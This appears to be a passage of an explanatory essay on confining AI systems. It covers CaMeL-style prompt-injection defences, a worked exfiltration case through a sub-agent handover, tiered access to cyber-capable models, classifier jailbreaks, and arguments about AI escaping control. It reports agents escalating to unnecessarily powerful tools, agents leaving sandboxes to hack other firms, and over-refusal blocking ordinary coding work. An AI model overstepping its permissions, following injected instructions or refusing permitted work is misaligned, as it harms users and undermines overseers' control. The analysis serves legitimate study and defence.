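In evaluations from 2026, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks researchers tried, but it also made agents complete fewer tasks. Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With the paper's own system, the agent completed 59, and few attacks succeeded.

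One drawback is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so someone first has to document the exact format of what each tool returns. The planner also can't write a program to carry out a to-do list that it isn't allowed to read. Using a computer through its screen is harder still, because the planner has to anticipate whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

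Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on professional tasks that a main agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which is still a large loss.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, with or without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark may lack attacks that work on it, and larger tests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model they included. CaMeL still has an advantage because its protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

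### What a sub-agent inherits

The attacks on GPT-4.1 that still succeeded all exploited the handover from one agent to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to three agents: one that searched a database, one that sent messages, and a main agent that directed both. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

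The database agent and the main agent followed their programs, but the main agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent followed its own rules in treating everything in that request as coming from its user, so the untrusted text became trusted. Its planner read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

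Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted content. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels, and having the software reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. With these changes, no attack on the benchmark succeeded on any of the five models. The separate channels lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. They don't solve every problem with groups of agents, since individually harmless permissions can still be harmful in combination.

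### Agents that use more power than they need

Broad permissions are a risk even when nobody is attacking. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied how often agents choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. To answer a question about a calendar, an agent might use a tool that only reads calendars or one that can also open the user's email and files. They used 544 simulated scenarios, each offering three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. They also made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, to see whether the agent would try another narrow tool or switch to a broad one.

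Six of the eleven models used a broad tool too soon in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The faults had nothing to do with permissions, and a third narrow tool was still available after two failures, though many people would also switch at that point.

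Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is unsurprising because the user's request was harmless and the agent had permission to use every tool. Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating worked better, but they became less effective once tools began to fail.

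The largest improvement came from training models on the problem itself. Yang and colleagues showed them examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with narrow tools and penalize escalating early. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with little loss of general ability. An operator who knows the narrow tool is enough can cut the rate to zero by removing the broad one, so this training matters most when nobody can tell in advance whether the narrow tool will be enough.

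### Misuse of proper permissions

Permission limits can't prevent an adversary from misusing what the agent needs for its job. In the task with Dana's email, the send tool becomes available at step 4, when the text from step 2 may still be in the model's context. An instruction hidden in that text could get the assistant to put a malicious link in a reply to the right person. Iyer and Suresh Babu say their method doesn't stop this kind of attack or harm from mislabelled tools.

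CaMeL has a similar limit. Untrusted data can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which existing steps the program takes. If the program pays any invoice marked as approved, an attacker can send a forged invoice with that mark. The operator's rules might catch the forgery, but only if someone has written a rule for it.

Both designs also rely on the user being trustworthy. They protect an employee from a stranger's email but don't stop an employee from asking for a colleague's salary letters. The company can prevent this by limiting the assistant to what the person asking can access, but an employee in payroll could still read the letters and leak them.

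In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using the company's own AI. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that control its currency. They also used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers.

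Whether least privilege would have prevented this depends on what the AI's job was. Narrower permissions could have closed that route if the job had nothing to do with those engineers' devices. But if the AI needed access to them, the thieves were misusing a permission it legitimately needed, and Binance would have had to put a limit somewhere else, such as a wallet that nobody could empty from a compromised device.

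### Flaws in the enclosure

Permission limits also depend on the software that enforces them. Iyer and Suresh Babu assume that an attacker can't get around the host's list of visible tools, and CaMeL needs the program that runs its plans to work correctly. But software has bugs, and a model that is good at finding them may be able to escape its limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in December 2026 European regulators were preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other firms.

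Narrowing permissions without changing the model is harder when the model is more capable, because the software that confines it has to be better. An email assistant with no hacking skill would probably stay inside a slightly flawed sandbox, while one that is an expert hacker might not. A company that only wants its email answered can make confinement easier by choosing a model that is less skilled at breaking out.

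## The case for limiting who gets which capabilities

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can either repair it or use it to break in. For this reason, some developers want to keep hazardous skills in their models but control who can use them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it in order to fix the code, and an attacker might send it with somebody else's code attached. Since the wording is the same, a model that treats all such requests alike must either fail the programmer or help the attacker.

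The alternative is to vary a model's capabilities according to who is using it. Each user or deployment has a capability profile, which is the set of capabilities switched on for it. For example, a hospital's security team might be able to use a model's hacking skills, while the receptionists get the public version.

Limiting who gets which capabilities works best for skills that few people need for legitimate reasons. It does little to stop a fraudster from misusing an email assistant, because millions of people have good reasons to want a persuasive letter or an invoice. Developers have mainly applied it to cybersecurity and biology.

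### How a tiered release works

Most users get a restricted default version. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Anyone who wants more access has to prove who they are and describe their work. In OpenAI's programme, individuals submit a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026). If the developer approves a user, it gives them a more permissive version for certain purposes and monitors their behaviour.

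OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The default GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions of the software, while the version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration. The second request was to run the attack against a live website. The defenders' version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and tried it on a local test server.

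The developer can't tell from a web address whether the user has permission to attack the site, so at the highest level it has to trust the user. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at checking which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

### From Trusted Access to Mythos 5

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on software for hours or days without help. OpenAI designed the programme to interrupt verified users less often, and invited some teams to use more permissive models.

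Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was more restrictive at first. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

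A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes plans to expand the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

In June, Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, with blocks on high-risk requests. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those blocks lifted and went to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Within days, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Fable 5 was back by the start of July.

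### Skills, refusals or both

The tiers differ in what they give vetted users:

| Version for vetted users | Difference from the public version |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Same model, fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals and some added skills |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, first preview | Mainly fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | Fewer refusals and somewhat more skill |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A more skilled model, with no public version |
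| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2 | Same model as Fable, with blocks lifted in approved fields |

One skill added to GPT-5.4-Cyber was analysing a compiled program without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain is small, so the main difference is still which requests each model will carry out.

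Fable 5 sends requests that its classifier blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while Mythos 5 scored 78%. A public user who asks for help with an attack therefore gets a much less skilled model if the classifier recognizes the request, but anyone who gets past the classifier can use the skills of Mythos 5. Developers could avoid this by putting hazardous skills in a removable module and leaving it out of the public version, if they can get such modules to work.

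### Separate permission for biology

A developer can give a user access to capabilities in one hazardous field while blocking those in another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic made this change partly because of a test in which models had to predict how genetic changes to a virus used to deliver gene therapy would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

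Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. By November, organizations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### The terms in December 2026

Anthropic's newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9 and still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's line of restricted models has reached GPT-6 Cyber. Since October, Anthropic has divided access for security work into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

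| Tier | Approved work | Who can apply | Users per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and the tools for them | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

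No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to serve clients. A company applying for Red Team Access for its own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

Anthropic also keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default to look for attacks spread over many requests that seem harmless individually. Some customers are exempt. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible customers store the data themselves while automated monitoring continues.

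### How well the blocks hold

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested it on offensive cybersecurity tasks without trying to evade the classifiers, and the model made no progress. An outside partner then tried single harmful requests, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), and Fable 5 complied with none. In more than 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would work on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic acknowledged that it probably can't prevent them all. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

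A jailbreak prompted the US restrictions in June. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That shows Anthropic could fix a known problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier would block new techniques. Defences against prompt injection have stopped fixed attacks and then failed when attackers adapted.

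Some experts doubted that the jailbreak mattered much. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. The Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. If Stamos was right, the jailbreak got past the block but let attackers do little that they couldn't already do with other models.

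### How much legitimate work they stop

Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This average includes everyone who uses the model for essays or spreadsheets, so it is a poor measure of how much the classifiers hinder security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work.

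Restrictions can also stop fairly ordinary programming. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (April 2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The agent returned an error saying the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

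Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks must have stopped harmless work.

Safeguards now lower performance only slightly on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. A virologist would probably notice a much larger difference. Vetted users also still get some refusals, even for work that their tier allows.

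### Stolen accounts and hostile files

Vetting is aimed at human adversaries. A criminal without a convincing identity or employer has to settle for the public version, steal an account or persuade someone to share one. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 used a fake job interview, and criminals would be tempted to try the same trick on employees of a vetted security firm.

Both companies therefore set rules for account security. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. On December 15, Anthropic will extend a similar rule to Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy and use elsewhere. Organizations in the higher tiers need background checks and company-controlled devices. If one of them exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within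 the limit. These measures make it harder to steal or share an account, but they depend partly on organizations being honest about their security, and an approved employee can still misuse the model.

Vetting protects much less against an outside AI or person who plants instructions for a vetted user's agent to read. Security teams are particularly exposed because they use agents to examine malware and other material that attackers wrote. The classifiers might stop a public model from following a hidden instruction to attack another computer, but the developer has deliberately relaxed those blocks in a version made for vetted users. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to control outbound network connections, which should help, but it does so by limiting permissions rather than by checking identity.

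An identity check also can't change the system's aims. In an automated assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and expected the same of Fable 5 because it has the same underlying model. A restricted release means the model runs in fewer places, but the organizations that received Mythos Preview maintain some of the world's most important software, where a system with a hidden aim could do the most damage.

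### Who decides

Once access to a model becomes an advantage in cybersecurity, the companies that control access gain power over everyone else in the field, and they also profit from selling it. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's approach is to decide who gets access using clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate those decisions over time. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing.

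For now, Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible if the aim is to keep the model from spreading, but assessing them requires judgement, unlike checking a passport.

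Governments can also help decide who gets access. In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected that this should not become "the long-term default". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described confusion over the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gave companies early access to advanced models. The US government still helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access.

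### Small defenders and the time to patch

Mythos Preview went mainly to large organizations, but small ones also need to protect themselves. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that its broader approach would let local water utilities use advanced tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can now qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access if they have a paid plan. Anthropic aims to answer those applications in two days. It aims to finish Red Team reviews in two weeks, but they are taking longer because of high demand.

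Anthropic also lets people benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since August, its Claude Security product has used Mythos to scan customers' code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but customers can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, and announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Business customers can use the scanner without joining the verification programme. An attacker could still benefit from submitting someone else's code, so the product's safety depends largely on customers scanning only code they own.

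Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders time before criminals get similar models. By late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Until someone patches a flaw, anyone with a good enough model may be able to find it too. OpenAI predicted in February that many such models would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight.

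## The case that limits on single systems do little

A fraudster who can't get approval to use a restricted model or break into a company's email assistant can still download an open-weight model and ask it for a polite letter about an overdue invoice. Some sceptics conclude that defenders should worry less about what each model can do and more about stopping the fraud itself. Others distrust limits because they think an AI capable enough to matter will always be able to do far more than its operators ask, so giving it a harmless job doesn't make it safe.

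### An ordinary email

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, that whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to get them to open a malicious page or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are behind a link. Project managers send messages like that every day. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

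The same problem comes up with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could get accurate summaries of news stories from a model that refused to write anything false, then add the misleading context. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

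They allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because the public would lose much less from that than from blocking all emails. By the same reasoning, a developer can restrict a skill without knowing anyone's intentions if few people need it for honest work. That is a sizeable concession, since advocates of restriction mostly have skills like virology in mind.

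### Defences where the attack lands

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which people can control without drastic measures. They describe a phishing attack as a chain of tasks: searching social media for personal details, choosing targets, writing the messages and using the passwords that victims give away. They argue that none of these tasks is malicious by itself, and that the harm comes from how the attacker's own software combines them. This is hard to accept for the last task, since there is rarely a legitimate reason to use harvested passwords. It is true of the others, and a model that performs only one of them has no access to the rest of the chain.

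Those who think limits on single systems do little would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, where attackers use its output. Defences against phishing include mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating system security features and staff training. A mail filter works the same way whether a restricted model, an open-weight model or a person wrote the email.

A developer could instead supply the missing context, for example by letting the model read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. Kapoor and Narayanan reject this because it violates least privilege and exposes more personal data to theft. They recommend least privilege for AI systems in consequential settings. They also note that people are good at building tightly scoped tools for the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as parts of nuclear reactor control. They are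 therefore mostly sceptical of limits on skills and users, and have little objection to narrowing permissions.

Some critics group many limits on skills and users under "nonproliferation", which means trying to keep powerful capabilities in few hands. Such measures include removing dual-use skills from trained models and stopping other developers from fine-tuning them. These critics expect most of them to make society less safe in the long run, because defenders lose useful tools while a determined attacker can train a replacement. If many products run on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. A defence that depends on secrecy can also fail when someone leaks a model's parameters.

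Kapoor and Narayanan are more favourable to one measure that restricted-access programmes use. A company that hosts its own model can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which they consider far easier than judging each request as it arrives. Anthropic's records of Mythos use serve this purpose.

### Replies from those who favour restriction

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment, and that blanket statements don't help in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, so they and O'Keefe disagree largely about how many there are.

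Safety engineering suggests a better reply. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. A company that deploys an assistant for one job can likewise supply much of the context that a general model lacks. If the assistant only writes to the company's suppliers, the host software can check each recipient against a list. It could then refuse a request for 500 letters to strangers about overdue invoices without guessing at anyone's motives, though the same request might be routine at a debt collection agency. But this works only when the operator is honest, because a fraudster who runs a model at home controls the context.

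Advocates of restriction can also point out that downstream defences are burdensome and often missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2024 that these defences demand a great deal from the rest of society. For instance, because any video might now be AI-generated, everyone has to find new ways to check what they see. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they called US policy on resilience underwhelming and said that many schools, hospitals and power grids were under-defended.

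Their view of cybersecurity had also become more cautious. In 2025 they wrote that advances in automated bug-finding tend to favour defenders. By May 2026 they thought AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, as the first internet worms had, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They called Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and wanted governments to prepare for a time when everyone has the same capabilities.

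In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that measures to keep dangerous models from spreading may have a place in a broader strategy, but thinks they are the wrong main approach over any period longer than a couple of years. How long restrictions can delay misuse depends partly on whether developers can release open-weight models without hazardous skills, and on whether people who download them can put those skills back.

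Kapoor and Narayanan expect the downstream defences that protect against human adversaries to also protect against an AI that acts against its operators, and they regard a catastrophe of that kind as speculative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both points, particularly the idea that controlling AI systems is enough if their aims are wrong.

### The argument from necessary generality

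Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from that last danger. They believe that AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, and they doubt that developers can avoid this by giving such AI only harmless tasks. They explain why in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had published an earlier version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Together, the two texts give this argument:

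1. A weak system can be safe, but it won't stop another developer from building a dangerous one a few months later. (Yudkowsky's example of a very safe object is a sponge.)
2. To remove the danger, someone has to use AI for a task big enough to change the strategic situation, by preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.
3. People can't do this by themselves, or they could do it now, so the AI must have abilities that people lack.
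4. The kind of thinking that solves such a hard problem also works on other problems, including how to escape human control.
5. Operators who restrict the AI to one use therefore still have a system that is able to do the rest, and their safety depends on what it is trying to achieve.

Yudkowsky and Soares heard senior people in AI propose using a very persuasive system to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development, a task that would only require it to talk. They answer that if good arguments are enough, people should present them now. If they aren't enough, the system must be able to predict people's reactions in detail and steer them towards an unlikely result, and it could use the same ability on its operators.

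Another proposal is an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a separate program checks. This restricts the system's actions much more tightly, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theorem would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. The AI couldn't prove "I am safe to use", because nobody knows how to state that English sentence mathematically. Some people have suggested a worldwide ban on any AI that does more than prove theorems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that could perhaps work, but all of the safety would then come from the ban rather than the theorem prover.

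The argument depends on the premise that skill at very hard tasks carries over to other tasks. Yudkowsky illustrates this by saying that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. That is true, but only because a car's colour makes no difference to driving. A system that drives cars of every colour still can't fly a helicopter. Whether an AI that is brilliant at biology can also hack computers depends on how much the two kinds of work have in common, which the car example doesn't show.

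Rob Bensinger, who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, stated the premise more carefully in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Bensinger suspects that someone could in principle build a narrow system that matches human experts across an entire hard science but can't reason about the others. However, Bensinger very strongly expects people to find a way to build general reasoners first, as evolution did. The premise is therefore a forecast about which kind of system is easier to build, and experiments on confining strong systems to one field could support or weaken it.

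Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from experience. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did little for the economy, while ChatGPT made people expect enormous changes. They say they have found no narrow plan that would work, and suspect this is not a coincidence. But two systems are a small sample, and AlphaFold has been very useful to biologists while remaining narrow. AlphaFold hasn't changed the strategic situation, so it is a counterexample only to the broader claim that narrow systems are of little use.

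The best reply is that an AI doesn't have to change the strategic situation at all. Under Aguirre's proposals, the law would restrain dangerous systems, and narrow tools would only have to do their jobs well. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of this, since they want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The reply depends on governments cooperating and on narrow tools being good enough that people tolerate the ban. The physician Emilia Javorsky offers some support on the second point in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, where she argues that the promise of a cure from superintelligence fails under scrutiny. If she is right, patients would lose less by waiting for it.

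An email assistant doesn't have to save the world, so even if the whole argument is right, a company can protect its payroll file by choosing a weaker model or withdrawing a permission. But Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such measures would contain a system far more capable than the people who set them.

### Dangerous within one field

An AI system restricted to one field can still do great harm within it. For a 2021 conference talk on the misuse of AI for drug discovery, researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a program designed to find medicines and had it search for poisons instead. It proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). The program was already about as narrow as Drexler or Aguirre would want. Making it narrower would hardly have helped,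 because a program has to recognize toxic molecules to avoid them. But it produced only designs, and a poisoner would still have needed the materials, equipment and skill to make one.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI continues to be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, the first society-wide harms should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological skills. Many organizations are building such models, including biological design tools, which propose new proteins or other biological molecules. A large cyberattack doesn't require a general system either.

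In cybersecurity, narrow tools of this kind have existed for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed huge numbers of odd inputs to software to see what breaks it. Kapoor and Narayanan say fuzzers have long been "superhuman" at finding flaws, and anyone can download one for free. Defenders benefited from them because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Internet worms had earlier caused more disruption, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

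Biology may differ from cybersecurity because a software company can fix a flaw and send the patch to customers within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps between designing a weapon and producing it. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps they find. These measures would also help against an attacker who doesn't use AI.

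Advocates of restriction argue that access to a dangerous narrow tool should be limited, since very few people need to design viruses. Limiting access works only while somebody controls the tool. Developers who want to publish its parameters can leave data on hazardous viruses out of its training, but this helps only if users can't restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. Both measures also depend on a design tool being of little use to someone without training in biology, which may not be true if a general model can run the tool for them and explain the results.

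## Whether a strong system can be confined to one field

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger expect strong general systems to be easier to build than strong narrow ones. This has been true of language models so far. The models that are best at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They ran experiments on two possible reasons for this. A network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill, and the skills of a general network may be hard to separate after training.

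### Learning a hard skill without the easy ones

The first experiments use a puzzle about strings of zeros and ones. Some of the bits are switches and the rest are data. Each switch stands for a fixed set of positions in the data. When one switch is on, the answer is whether the number of ones in its positions is odd or even (the parity). When several are on, the network has to count the ones in all their positions together. It has to learn which positions belong to which switch from examples with correct answers.

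Suppose the data are 1 0 1 1 0 1, switch A stands for positions 1 and 4, and switch B stands for positions 2 and 6.

| Switches on | Bits to count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | even |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | odd |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | odd |

A network that can already solve A and B separately doesn't need to learn the last row from scratch. It can combine its two answers, because an even count plus an odd count is always odd.

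The real puzzle had 64 data bits and four switches with four positions each. With all four switches on, the answer depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this hard version alone, each from a different random starting point, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. When they also included examples with only one switch on, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard version, typically within 200 million examples.

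The difference makes sense given how parity works. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. For a single switch there are only 635,376 possibilities. Once a network has learned the four switches separately, it only has to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers also learned faster and more often than networks with one, as one would expect if the first layer solves the parts and the second combines them.

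Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text. The extra training was also not very broad, since it consisted entirely of parts of the hard puzzle. By analogy, a model for kidney disease might need to learn some chemistry, but not Finnish or hacking. So the result is better evidence that a narrow system needs the foundations of its field than that it needs to be general. That need could still be a safety problem if the foundations are hazardous, as they might be for a model that designs vaccines.

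A model can be trained on a single subject if the subject is small enough. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model trained only on 60,000 synthetic examples of one engineering calculation for shafts. Its developers didn't compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, so it isn't known whether the narrow training made it better or worse at the calculation.

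### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

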